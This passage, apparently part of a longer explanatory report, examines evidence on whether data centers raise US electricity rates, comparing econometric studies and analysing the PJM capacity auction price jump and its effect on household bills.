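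Zhou and colleagues model all 38.9 GW of data centers on the existing Texas grid, with nothing new built. The shortfall equals 9.5% to 13.4% of the electricity the grid delivers. In every three-hour period from May through October, the price in at least one place exceeds ERCOT's $5,000 cap on offers. At that point the modeled price depends mostly on the penalty the researchers chose for a power shortage, and little on any plant's costs.

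Data centers need transmission lines to deliver the power from new plants. When the researchers allowed new generation and batteries but no new transmission lines, and new gas plants only where gas plants already exist, serving the load cost an average of $16.7 billion a year. Allowing new lines as well reduced that to $4.54 billion.

They also placed 5 GW of data centers at one location at a time. Without new construction, the shortfall near Houston was about 35 GWh over the season. At Childress, in a part of Texas with weak transmission, it was 18.7 TWh, most of what the data centers would use. When the model could add both power plants and transmission lines, it met demand at every location, and the average Texas price rose by $4.1 to $4.6 per MWh wherever the data centers were placed. That supports Johnson and his colleagues' finding that the location of data centers has little effect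 on the average price, but only for a grid that has time to expand.

On the existing grid, location matters more. Kay and colleagues calculated where computing would take place if transmission had no limits and companies wanted only to minimize the cost of generating power. Texas would have handled about 49% of it in 2024 and 2025, instead of 11.7%, while the share in Virginia and the Carolinas would have dropped from 38.8% to less than 1%. Since 2021, this would have saved between $50 million and $100 million in most months, or roughly 13% to 26% of the generation costs that data centers added. Real savings would be smaller, because transmission is limited and companies care about more than the price of power.

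A dispatch model can also give the smaller increase. Its prices cover only running costs, so demand has little effect on them in a region with plenty of spare gas plants. In a capacity expansion model, prices also have to cover the cost of any new plants. This may be one reason the Dallas Fed's 12.3% is well below the 57% study's upper figure of 29%.

Fixed supply is a fairly realistic assumption for 2028. Crosier and colleagues report that new gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, so a company that orders one now will probably not have it by 2030. Developers can build wind and solar farms faster, but permits and local opposition often delay them. Investors may also hold back because each new plant lowers the price their existing plants receive. Actual construction by 2030 will probably fall between the Dallas Fed's fixed list of plants and the 57% study's unrestricted building.

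### Can more demand lower retail rates?

Data centers can raise the wholesale price and still lower retail rates if they pay enough of the cost of the wires. Kay and colleagues calculated when this could happen. Suppose fixed costs make up a share *s* of the average rate and data centers raise electricity use by a fraction *d*. Let *η* (eta) be the percentage by which supply grows when the wholesale price rises 1%. Even if data centers need no new wires at all, the average rate falls only if

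$$s \ge \frac{1+d}{1+d+\eta}$$

If demand rises 10% and *η* is 1, fixed costs must be at least 52% of the rate. If supply responds less, with an *η* of 0.3, the threshold is 79%, because the same increase in demand raises the wholesale price much more.

For rates to fall, transmission and distribution would have to make up at least 56% of the retail price in the median region and more than 80% in many others. The American Public Power Association puts the average share at 42%, which would not be enough. The share is closer to 60% for households, so their rates could fall in some regions if data centers really need no new wires. These thresholds are probably too high for places where utilities own their plants, since rates there follow average costs instead of the wholesale price.

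Watten and colleagues estimate that data centers modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024, but they caution that limits on new supply could reverse that effect.

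## Have data centers raised electricity bills so far?

Data centers have probably raised electricity bills a little, and not everywhere. Estimates of their effect from statistical studies of past rates range from a 6% decrease to a 2% increase in what households pay. The average US electricity price rose more than 29% between 2019 and 2025, so even the highest of these estimates explains only a small part of the rise. But several of the studies stop at 2024, and household rates have since risen much faster than inflation.

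### Why new demand can lower rates

A utility that sells more electricity can spread the fixed costs of its power plants, as well as its wires, over more megawatt-hours.

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year at an average of $100 per MWh, which brings in $1 billion and just covers its costs. Data centers then buy another 2 TWh. If that power costs $80 per MWh to supply, total costs rise to $1.16 billion and the average over 12 TWh falls to about $96.7. If it costs $150 per MWh, total costs rise to $1.3 billion and the average rises to about $108.3. In general,

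$$\text{change in average rate} = \frac{d\,(c-p)}{1+d}$$

where *p* is the old average rate, *c* is the cost per megawatt-hour of serving the new demand, and *d* is the new demand as a fraction of the old. The average falls whenever *c* is less than *p*.

Watten and colleagues argue that this was true nearly everywhere in the United States. Where the grid has spare capacity, *c* is little more than the cost of fuel. In the Northeast, wholesale power cost about 4 cents per kWh between 2014 and 2016, while customers paid more than 10 cents. Where new demand requires a new gas plant, Watten and colleagues add just under 4 cents for the plant, even after a 60% rise in construction costs. The total of about 8 cents is below the national average rate of 12 cents in those years, but it doesn't include new power lines, and a large data center may need many.

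Higher power prices can also cancel the saving. If the utility in the example buys its power from other companies, data centers may raise the price of the 10 TWh it was already buying. An increase of only $4 per MWh would cost $40 million, enough to bring the average back to $100. Watten and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a large increase in demand can raise what the utility pays every generator that isn't under contract.

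A lower average rate doesn't guarantee that households pay less, because the average includes data centers. If data centers pay $60 per MWh for power that costs $80 to supply, everyone else's rate rises to $104 even though the average falls to $96.7.

Regulators also have to use up-to-date sales figures. Burgess (2026) writes in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities are combining new cost estimates with old, lower sales figures. In the example, dividing the new costs of $1.16 billion by the old sales of 10 TWh would give a rate of $116 per MWh.

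### The EPRI study: household rates about 6% lower

Companies often build data centers where electricity is cheap and likely to stay cheap. If rates then rise slowly in those places, the data centers may appear to have kept them down. Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers open but has no other effect on electricity rates.

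The instrument is the length of interstate highway in each state under the 1947 federal plan. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which telecommunications companies later laid along the highways. Electricity rates in 2019 could not have influenced the plan.

The calculation has two steps. The researchers first predicted each state's data center capacity from the length of its planned highways, along with its population, economic output and household electricity use. They then tested whether states with more predicted capacity had lower household rates:

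$$\ln R_{st} = \beta\,\widehat{DC}_{st} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{st}$$

*R* is what households in state *s* paid for electricity in year *t*, and one of the controls is how much they used. *DC* with a hat is predicted data center capacity, measured on a nearly logarithmic scale. *ε* is the part of *R* that the other terms don't account for. If the instrument is valid, using predicted capacity removes the part of data center growth that results from cheap power.

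With data for 48 states from 2015 to 2024, they estimated that *β* was −0.035. Data center capacity in the average customer's state grew by 1.6 on the logarithmic scale between 2019 and 2024, and 1.6 times 0.035 gives a decrease of about 6%. (The researchers describe 1.6 as growth of 160%, but on this scale it is closer to a fivefold increase. That leaves the 6% unchanged, but a doubling of capacity would then lower rates by about 2.4%, not the 3.5% they give.)

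The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centers opened. Its F-statistic, which measures the strength of the prediction, is 7.9, and a common rule of thumb treats values below 10 as a warning sign. The researchers therefore used the Anderson-Rubin test, which remains reliable when the predictor is weak. It rules out an increase in rates, but the decrease could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

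The 6% also comes from applying an estimate for the whole decade to growth since 2019. The estimate based only on data from 2019 to 2024 has a stronger instrument, with an F-statistic of 21.6, but the effect is half as large. For the same growth in capacity, rates would be roughly 3% lower. This conversion is approximate because the shorter estimate counts new capacity from 2019 instead of 2015.

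The Anderson-Rubin test cannot show whether the instrument is valid. Highways also attract warehouses and factories, which buy electricity and help pay for the grid. Controlling for population and economic output removes some of that effect, but perhaps not all.

The 1947 plan never changes, so it can't be used to compare a state with its own past. The study instead compares states within the same region. California, Texas, Florida and New York, the four most populous states, each form their own region, so they have almost no influence on the estimate. Virginia is compared only with North and South Carolina.

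The researchers found no effect when they looked at year-to-year changes. They suggest that data centers lower rates slowly. But the same result would appear if states with more planned highways had always had cheaper power. Checking those states' rates before the data centers opened would help distinguish the two explanations.

According to Latitude Media, utilities own EPRI and profit from selling power to data centers. That isn't a reason to reject the estimate, since the researchers explain their methods in detail and published the results that weaken their case. A bigger limitation is that the estimate only covers the period through 2024, when the AI construction boom was just beginning.

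### The MIT study: household rates about 2% higher

Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Who Pays for Growth?*, a working paper from MIT's energy policy center revised in October 2026. They linked data center arrivals between 2010 and 2024 to individual utilities' rates, investments and regulatory decisions. They found that a data center's arrival raises average retail rates by 2.7% and household rates by 2.1%. The household increase would add about $3.50 to a $165 monthly bill.

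The average increase is 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, which are private companies that earn a regulated profit. It is smaller at publicly owned utilities, and EconoTimes reports no increase at customer-owned cooperatives. The increase is also larger in states that have separated power plants from local utilities, where wholesale prices are passed on to customers more directly.

Investment explains part of the increase. Regulators let a utility earn a return on its rate base, which is the value of its equipment after depreciation. As Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, explain, a utility's permitted revenue is

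$$\text{revenue} = \text{rate base} \times \text{rate of return} + \text{operating expenses and depreciation}$$

If the 10 TWh utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for data centers, an 8% return and $30 million in annual depreciation add $110 million to its yearly costs. That is $11 per MWh before the data centers use any power. The extra cost per MWh shrinks as the data centers fill with computers and buy more electricity.

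Meeks and colleagues found that utilities' investments and rate bases grow after data centers arrive, but rates rise less where the utility makes better use of its equipment. Spreading fixed costs therefore seems to hold rates down, but on average the effect was too small to offset the new spending.

### Smaller increases in other studies

Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimated what rates would have been without the data centers added between 2020 and 2025. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the additions raised household rates by $1.70 per MWh, or about $1.50 on a 900 kWh bill, and industrial rates by $5.40 per MWh.

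The household figure of 4% is a share of the total increase in rates over those years, not a 4% increase in rates. The $1.70 is less than 1% of today's rate of about $183 per MWh.

The researchers found no clear increase from data centers owned by the largest technology companies, but they did find one from colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other businesses. The effect on households was also smaller at utilities that were already using their equipment heavily. That is surprising because, under the fixed-cost argument, utilities with idle equipment should benefit most. Experience may matter more, since the effect was also smaller at utilities used to serving large factories.

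Harvard reports that the team received no research funding from the companies discussed and that Netessine was a part-time Amazon Scholar until April 2026.

Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California also found a small increase. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief that Hiatt co-wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, reports their main result that household rates rise by 0.62%, or less than $1 a month, when a utility's data center capacity doubles. The increase appears mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no clear effect at investor-owned ones.

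That is the reverse of what Meeks and colleagues found. Ryu and Hiatt suggest that small utilities are less able to protect themselves from changes in wholesale prices. The MIT team's results fit a different explanation, that investor-owned utilities build more and earn a profit on what they build. The two studies cover different years and measure growth differently, but neither difference clearly explains why their results conflict, so it is too early to say which kind of utility is riskier for households.

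Ryu and Hiatt also found a larger effect on wholesale prices. In four regional markets, including PJM and ERCOT, wholesale prices in a zone rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data center opened, more than three times the retail increase from a doubling of capacity. Household bills can rise less than wholesale prices because utilities own plants, sign long-term contracts and average their costs over large areas. Kay and colleagues estimate a 6.9% increase in national wholesale prices for 2025, which would add at most about 3% to a household bill if generation makes up 40% of the bill.

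### Comparing neighbors

Other researchers have looked for local effects by comparing rate changes in places with and without data centers, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if rates rise by 1.5 cents per kWh in counties where a data center opens and by 1.2 cents in similar counties where none does, the estimated effect is 0.3 cents.

Georgia Tech researchers compared US counties in the three years before and after a data center opened, between 2010 and 2024. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a small average increase in electricity rates in some counties. The Georgia Tech team warns that companies may choose counties that were already growing faster. The team also measured rates by county, but utilities usually spread their costs over many counties, so the comparison may have missed part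 of the effect.

Researchers at Rutgers University used even smaller areas, combining household electricity spending in 22,834 ZIP codes across 24 states with the locations of 2,277 data centers. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026) reports that a nearby data center added about $2.09 to a typical monthly bill between 2014 and 2024. The effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors and compared whole utility territories.

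Households in the same utility territory generally pay the same rates, however far they live from a data center. Comparing those near a data center with those farther away can show whether living nearby costs more, but not whether data centers have raised the rate that everyone pays.

### State comparisons

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded lab, and the consulting firm Brattle compared electricity rates across states. Between 2019 and 2024, rates tended to rise less in states where demand grew quickly, according to Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025). Latitude Media reports that the lab reached the same conclusion in 2026 with newer data. Beer and colleagues note that the pattern did not hold in PJM's territory.

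This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. Cheap power attracts data centers, while expensive power encourages people to use less. California's rates rose sharply because of wildfires, and its electricity demand fell. New York also had a large rate increase and falling demand. In Texas and Virginia, demand grew rapidly and rates rose little, but this contrast does not show that Californians would have paid less if more data centers had opened in their state.

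Watten and colleagues point out the same weakness in the Berkeley Lab comparison, which is why they used the highway plan.

### Studies paid for by the data center industry

Beer and colleagues at E3, an energy consultancy, reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded the review and read it before publication. Some of the evidence they reviewed was E3's own work, including a study for Virginia's legislature that found no shift of costs to households, and another that found the average Amazon data center paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

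Data centers can raise everyone's rates even if they pay their full share of costs. If new demand pushes the wholesale price from $40 to $50 per MWh, data centers and households both pay $50. Households' bills rise even though they aren't subsidizing data centers. The E3 review therefore addresses a narrower question than whether data centers have raised bills.

*The Load Factor Effect*, a study by the consultancy E3, estimates what Dominion's Virginia customers would have paid in 2023 with fewer data centers. CloudHQ, a data center company, paid for the study. E3 removed about 1.6 GW of data center demand that forecasters had not expected in 2018, along with the gas plants, transmission lines and solar farms that Dominion could have avoided. It then divided the remaining costs among the remaining customers.

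Households paid 13.4 cents per kWh. Without the extra data centers, they would have paid an average of 13.6 cents, so a home using 1,000 kWh a month saved about $2 a month. Total costs would have been lower without those data centers, but households would have paid a larger share of those costs.

E3 tested 2,187 versions of this calculation, and the actual rate was lower than in 98% of them. Because 2,187 is three to the seventh power, E3 seems to have tried three values for each of seven assumptions. If all seven share a flaw, so do all the results, so the finding isn't 98% certain. For example, E3 lists avoided investments among the costs it removed, but not the lower price Dominion might have paid for power on PJM's market. The estimate also covers only one year, before PJM's capacity price jumped.

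### Why do the studies disagree?

| Researchers | Years | What they compared | Effect on household rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015 to 2024 | States in the same region | About 6% lower by 2024 |
| Meeks and colleagues | 2010 to 2024 | Utilities' rates as data centers arrived | 2.1% higher |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | 2020 to 2025 | 42 utilities, with estimated rates without new data centers | Less than 1% higher |
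| Ryu and Hiatt | 2015 to 2025 | Utilities with different growth in data centers | 0.62% higher per doubling of capacity |
| Rutgers researchers | 2014 to 2024 | ZIP codes | $2.09 a month higher, or no effect after controls |
| E3 | 2023 | Dominion's rates with and without some data centers | About $2 a month lower |

Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. A utility often pays for equipment before a new data center uses much power, so its rates may rise at first and fall later. Researchers who follow utilities as data centers arrive are more likely to see the early increase. Watten and colleagues compare states that have accumulated different amounts of capacity, which gives more weight to long-term effects. But the Rutgers team found that new data centers take four to five years to affect local bills. If so, the full effect of data centers that opened in 2023 and 2024 won't appear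 until 2027 to 2029.

The effect on rates also depends on spare capacity. The same 2 TWh of new demand lowers the average rate if it costs $80 per MWh to serve and raises it if it costs $150. A national average combines places where new demand raises rates with places where it lowers them, so whether it shows an increase or a decrease can depend on which utilities and years the researchers include.

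The most serious problem is that nearly all of these methods miss costs that data centers impose on everyone at once. Suppose two utilities buy power in the same market, and data centers open in the territory of only one. The new demand raises the market price, adding $4 per MWh to both utilities' rates. The utility with the data centers also spreads its fixed costs over more sales, which lowers its rates by $3. Its rates rise by $1 overall, while the other utility's rise by $4. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that data centers lowered rates by $3, even though customers of both utilities pay more.

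Something like this happened in New Jersey, where household bills rose 17% to 20% in June 2025 after PJM's capacity price rose, partly because of data centers in other states. Comparing ZIP codes within New Jersey would not reveal the effect of those data centers.

Watten and colleagues tried to measure how data centers affect rates in neighboring states. They estimated a small increase, but highways in neighboring states predicted data centers so poorly (an F-statistic of 0.7) that the data are consistent with an increase or decrease of any size. Their 6% decrease is therefore an estimate of how data centers changed rates in the states where they opened, relative to other states in the region, and is weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

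The increases estimated in the other studies may be too low for the same reason, and the true national effect through 2024 could be somewhat above 2%. It is unlikely to be many times larger, because the average household rate rose roughly in line with inflation between 2019 and 2024. That leaves little room for a large increase from data centers unless other costs fell.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

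Household electricity rates rose by about 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and the preliminary average for July 2026 was 4.9% higher than a year earlier. Virginia's rates had risen at about the national pace through 2024, before the 26.3% jump that Facilities Dive reported.

These figures include every cause of higher rates, so they don't show how much data centers contributed. The timing makes data centers an obvious possible cause. In Heatmap polls that NCEA cites, the share of respondents who blamed data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in the summer of 2025 to 53% a year later. But utilities also raised rates in 2025 to pay for investments they had made years earlier.

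Evidence specific to 2025 is still limited. The Harvard and Penn researchers included that year and found only a small effect on household rates, but their estimate is an average over the whole period starting in 2020, so it could hide a late increase.

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated a larger burden. They studied four major grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that data center growth caused $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs on those grids in 2025. Data centers paid $3.12 billion of that, and households paid most of the other $5.13 billion. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) adds that lower-income rural households paid a disproportionate share.

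Spread over all 4,051 TWh of US electricity demand in 2025, $5.13 billion is about $1.27 per MWh. That is a little more than $1, or about 1%, on a 900 kWh bill, which is broadly consistent with the small national increases in the other studies. The cost per household would be higher on the four grids.

Feng and You also estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 17% around Dallas-Fort Worth and almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. In March, Kay and colleagues had found very small effects in Texas and California as a whole. Both findings could be right if full transmission lines kept most of the increase close to the data centers.

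### What else has raised rates?

The causes vary by state. After adjusting for inflation, rates rose in 27 states between 2019 and 2025 and fell in 23, including Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada. Without that adjustment, household rates rose most in California (13 cents per kWh), Maine (9 cents) and Massachusetts (8 cents). None of the three is among the states where data center growth is most concentrated.

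Rivera Rivota and colleagues, whose review received support from Google's charitable arm, describe several causes:

- **Wildfires.** Preventing fires and paying for the damage account for about 17% of the revenue that California utilities collect, or roughly 4 cents per kWh.
- **Storms.** After the 2024 hurricanes, household rates in Florida rose by 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kWh. The average Central Maine Power household pays about $20 a month for repairs after that year's winter storms.
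- **Aging equipment.** About 70% of the country's power transformers and transmission lines are at least 25 years old. Utilities spent $50.9 billion on local distribution systems in 2023, 160% more than in 2003, mainly to replace equipment, protect it from extreme weather and connect renewable energy.
- **Materials.** Copper costs about 50% more than in 2016.

Each wildfire or storm cost is much larger than the $1.70 per MWh that the Harvard and Penn researchers attribute to data centers. Four cents per kWh equals $40 per MWh.

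Natural gas prices are another major cause. They rose after 2021, and the Rutgers researchers found that bills then increased everywhere, whether or not a data center was nearby. NCEA blames regulators for adding wind and solar power that cannot run on demand, but its brief doesn't test that claim against the data on data centers.

More increases are likely. Investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019. Some of that money would replace old equipment and some would serve data centers. The same transmission line can do both, so it is hard to say how much of a bill is due to each.

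### Why the past may be a poor guide

Most of the evidence comes from years when the grid had spare capacity. US electricity demand fell by 0.3% a year from 2014 to 2020, then grew by only 1.5% a year through 2024, so a new data center could often use plants and lines that customers were already paying for. Crosier and colleagues make this objection to the EPRI result, and Watten and colleagues themselves warn that shortages could reverse it.

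When spare capacity runs out, utilities have to build new capacity, and gas turbines, transformers and solar panels have become more expensive. In the fixed-cost example, this raises the cost of serving data centers from $80 per MWh toward $150.

Data centers could also raise electricity bills by pushing up the price of natural gas. Generating their electricity accounted for only about 2% of US gas consumption in 2024, and the United States exported gas to a much larger world market, so Watten and colleagues expected data centers to have little effect on the price. But they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has pushed US gas exports to the limit of terminal capacity. While that lasts, exporters would lose valuable sales by shipping less gas abroad, so extra demand at home is more likely to raise the domestic price.

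Rates can also rise if demand is lower than expected. Suppose the 10 TWh utility builds enough for 2 TWh of data centers at the favorable cost of $80 per MWh, of which $50 is for plants and lines and $30 is for fuel. If the data centers buy only 0.5 TWh, the utility still owes $100 million a year for the new equipment. Its average rate rises to about $106 per MWh instead of falling to $96.70, unless the data centers' contracts require them to pay for capacity they don't use.

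## Why did capacity prices jump in the mid-Atlantic grid, and what did that do to bills?

PJM's capacity price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day from one auction to the next. Forecast demand had grown, power plants had closed, and PJM had reduced the amount of capacity it credited to many of the remaining plants. Customers began paying the higher price in June 2025. It added roughly $14 a month to the bill of a household that paid it in full, and data centers probably account for $7 to $11 of that.

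### How the auction works

PJM sets its capacity price by auction, with each auction covering a delivery year from June through May. It normally holds auctions three years ahead, but recent ones have come closer to delivery.

PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve margin, currently 20%, chosen so that shortages should occur on only one day in ten years. It also discounts each type of plant for the risk that it won't be available when needed. In the 2027/28 auction, for example, 100 MW of eight-hour batteries counted as 70 MW.

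Owners then offer their capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every accepted plant receives the same clearing price, which depends on how much capacity PJM can buy compared with its reliability requirement. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, describe the current demand curve. If *C* is the maximum price and *q* is the capacity bought as a percentage of the requirement, the price is

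$$P = \begin{cases} C & q \le 99 \\ C\left(1-\dfrac{q-99}{5}\right) & 99 < q \le 101.5 \\ C\left(\dfrac{106-q}{9}\right) & 101.5 < q \le 106 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the maximum price is $500 per MW-day, the requirement is 150,000 MW, and plants offer 152,250 MW at low prices. PJM can buy 101.5% of what it needs, so the price is $250. If a higher demand forecast raises the requirement by 1.5% and no new plants appear, PJM can buy only 100% of what it needs, and the price rises to $400. Every plant receives the extra $150 per MW-day, so the yearly cost rises by $8.3 billion although PJM buys no more capacity.

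A surplus of capacity protects customers from price jumps, but PJM's surplus had nearly disappeared. About 8,500 MW of offers went unsold in the 2024/25 auction, and only about 1,000 MW in the next one.

### Prices since 2024/25

The price first jumped in the 2025/26 auction, which ran from July 17 to 23, 2024, according to *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. The 57% study dates the jump to December 2024, but the source it cites is from July. PJM announced the results of the next three auctions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

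| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | PJM's estimate without the cap and floor | Capacity compared with the requirement | Total at auction prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap | Met | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | Met | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | 139 MW above | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | 6,517 MW below | $16.4 billion |
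| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | 6,831 MW below | $16.4 billion |

The prices come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and apply to most of its territory. A few areas paid more in the first two years. (Some accounts put the 2027/28 shortfall at 6,623 MW. The lower figure allows for customers who had agreed to cut their use when prices rise.)

The ninefold jump to $270 started from an unusually low price. From 2018/19 through 2024/25, the price averaged about $85 and peaked at $165, so the new price was about three times that average.

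The cap began with an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor in January 2025. It first covered two auctions, and PJM later extended it to two more, through 2029/30. There is also a floor of about $175. The small changes in price since 2026/27 come from how PJM calculates the cap, not from changes in supply and demand. PJM set the cap at $256.75 per megawatt of a gas turbine's full capacity, then divided by the share of that capacity it counts as reliable. That share was 78% for 2026/27 and 77% for 2027/28, as Langbein (2025) reported to PJM's members, which gives the $329.17 and $333.44 in the table.

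PJM missed the target by 6,831 MW, or about 4%, so it expects to operate with thinner reserves and more risk, though blackouts are not certain.

PJM estimates that without the price cap and floor, the 2028/29 auction would have cost customers $13.3 billion more and secured only 77 MW of additional capacity. That estimate uses the offers plant owners made, so it can't show whether higher prices would have persuaded companies to plan more plants. PJM warns that a low cap can discourage investment.

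### What the price adds to a household bill

A household's share of the capacity cost depends on how much electricity it uses when the whole grid is near its peak:

$$\text{monthly cost} = \text{price per MW-day} \times \text{peak demand in MW} \times 30$$

A home responsible for 2 kW (0.002 MW) of capacity would pay $1.74 a month at a price of $28.92 and $16.20 at $269.92, an increase of $14.46. At the later prices, it would pay about $20 a month. Without the cap and floor, it would have paid about $33 a month at the 2028/29 price.

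A home that uses 900 kWh a month draws about 1.2 kW on average, so 2 kW is a moderate assumption for its demand at the peak. If it instead drew twice its average, as Zhou and colleagues assumed for Texas, the 2025 increase would be about $18.

Actual wholesale costs support the estimate. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows that capacity costs jumped from $4.16 per MWh in May 2025 to $18.12 in June. They averaged $3.78 from January through May and $19.26 for the rest of the year, weighted by electricity use. The difference is 1.55 cents per kWh, or about $14 for 900 kWh.

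The Office of the People's Counsel (2025), which represents utility customers in Washington, D.C., estimated an increase of 1.7 cents per kWh. It put the increase in a household bill at 9%, or $10 a month, which implies a home using only about 590 kWh a month. At the same rate, a home using 900 kWh would pay about $15 more a month.

The higher capacity price accounts for only part of New Jersey's 17% to 20% bill increase in 2025. That increase added $20 to $24 to a $120 monthly bill, or $28 to $33 to a $165 bill. The state's capacity price rose from about $53 to $270 per megawatt-day, which added only about $13 a month for a customer with 2 kW of peak demand.

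Much of the rest probably came from the price of electricity itself. Between 2024 and 2025, PJM's total wholesale cost, including transmission, rose from $55.52 to $82.67 per MWh. Energy accounted for $16.69 of the increase and capacity for $9.48. Capacity's share would have been larger if the higher price had applied all year, but the auction still can't account for the whole rise in a 2025 bill.

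The totals in the table overstate what customers pay, because many are served by utilities that own plants or hold long-term contracts and so are protected from the auction price. Beer and colleagues cite a review that found some of the largest rate increases in Pennsylvania and Maryland, but only a minor effect on Dominion's customers.

Most of the increase has already reached bills. PJM's customers are now paying for capacity at the 2026/27 price, and the cap should keep the price near that level through May 2030. Any extra capacity PJM buys outside the regular auctions would cost more. In August 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a separate auction to fill the shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

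### How much did data centers contribute?

The market monitor calculated what each auction would have cost without data centers. For 2025/26, it attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion to them, as RTO Insider reported. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) puts the total attributed to data centers over four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges. These amounts include what data centers themselves pay.

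| Delivery year | Data center demand in PJM's forecast | Cost attributed to data centers | Share of cost | Share without the cap and floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7.9 GW | $9.3 billion | 63% | No cap |
| 2026/27 | 12.0 GW | $7.3 billion | 45% | 74% |
| 2027/28 | 17.1 GW | $6.5 billion | 40% | 74% |
| 2028/29 | — | $6.3 billion | 38% | — |

Because of the price cap, data centers' share of the cost falls even as their demand more than doubles. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand increases the shortage but not the price. The price floor also limits how far the modeled cost without data centers can fall. The last column, derived from percentages that Lahvis and colleagues report, shows that data centers' influence on the uncapped price did not decline.

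About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost for 2027/28 is for data centers that companies had not yet built, according to Utility Dive. These data centers may never open, and forecasts of demand from large new customers have been wrong in both directions. In summer 2025, that demand was 12% above the forecast in Dominion's territory and 14% above it around Chicago, but none of the expected demand appeared in three other areas.

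Beer and colleagues, whose review the data center industry funded, divided the first price jump differently:

| Cause | Change in price per MW-day |
|---|---|
| Higher forecast of peak demand | +$121 |
| Plants closing faster than new ones opened | +$89 |
| Changes in PJM's rules | +$82 |
| Lower assumed net cost of a new plant, and Dominion's return to the auction | −$50 |

Forecast peak demand had grown by 3.2 GW, and data centers accounted for about 93% of that growth. More than 9 GW of power plants closed between 2023 and 2025. Companies added 4.7 GW of gas plants and 10.2 GW of solar farms, but PJM counts only a small part of a solar farm's capacity.

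The main rule change came after many gas plants failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. From 2025/26 onward, PJM counted less of fossil-fuel plants' capacity. In the 2024/25 auction, 154,000 MW of installed capacity counted as 149,000 MW, while in the 2025/26 auction, 171,000 MW counted as only 136,000 MW. PJM measures its requirement in the same discounted megawatts, so the requirement fell too, which reduced the effect on the price. PJM also didn't count some plants that it was paying separately to stay open past their planned closing dates, though it has since started to.

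### Why the two estimates differ

Both estimates could be right, because on a steep demand curve each cause increases the effect of the others. Suppose the price is $50 with neither data centers nor plant closures, $100 with only data centers, $90 with only closures, and $250 with both. Removing data centers lowers the price from $250 to $90, which eliminates 80% of the $200 increase. Removing closures instead lowers it to $100, which eliminates 75%, so the two shares add up to 155%.

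The monitor's method produces the 80%. E3, where Beer and colleagues work, added the causes in every possible order and averaged the results. In this example, data centers add $50 if they are added first and $160 if they are added second, an average of $105, or about 53%. The monitor's method is suited to estimating how much customers would save without data centers, while E3's is one way to divide responsibility among the causes.

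E3 found that demand growth caused about half of the increase, but that share depends on whether the increase is measured before or after the reductions. Demand growth added $121, which is 50% of the net rise of $241 but 41% of the $292 that the three upward causes added before the reductions. E3 reconstructed the auction from public data and some assumptions, and did not model how individual plants bid.

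The monitor's estimate appears to assume that owners would have offered the same plants without data centers. But with less demand and lower prices, some owners might have closed plants, which would have pushed the price back up. Even by the monitor's figures, the auction would have cost about $5.4 billion without data centers, more than twice the previous year's $2.2 billion, so other causes also contributed to the increase.

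Data centers account for about $7 of the $14 monthly increase using E3's split, or about $11 using the monitor's. That is 4% to 7% of a $165 bill, well above the 2.1% that Meeks and colleagues estimated nationally. Their study ended before the higher price took effect, and comparing utilities within PJM would miss most of an increase that those utilities all share.

The two sides disagree less about later auctions. E3 attributes much of the further rise in 2026/27 to peak demand. PJM blames the 2027/28 shortfall on data center growth and supply chain problems. Greene and Willey argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (2026) that the market had come to depend too heavily on short-term prices.

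### Why high prices brought few new plants

High capacity prices should encourage companies to build, but only 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought for 2028/29 came from new plants or upgrades. Total credited capacity rose by much more, largely because PJM raised its reliability ratings for gas plants again.

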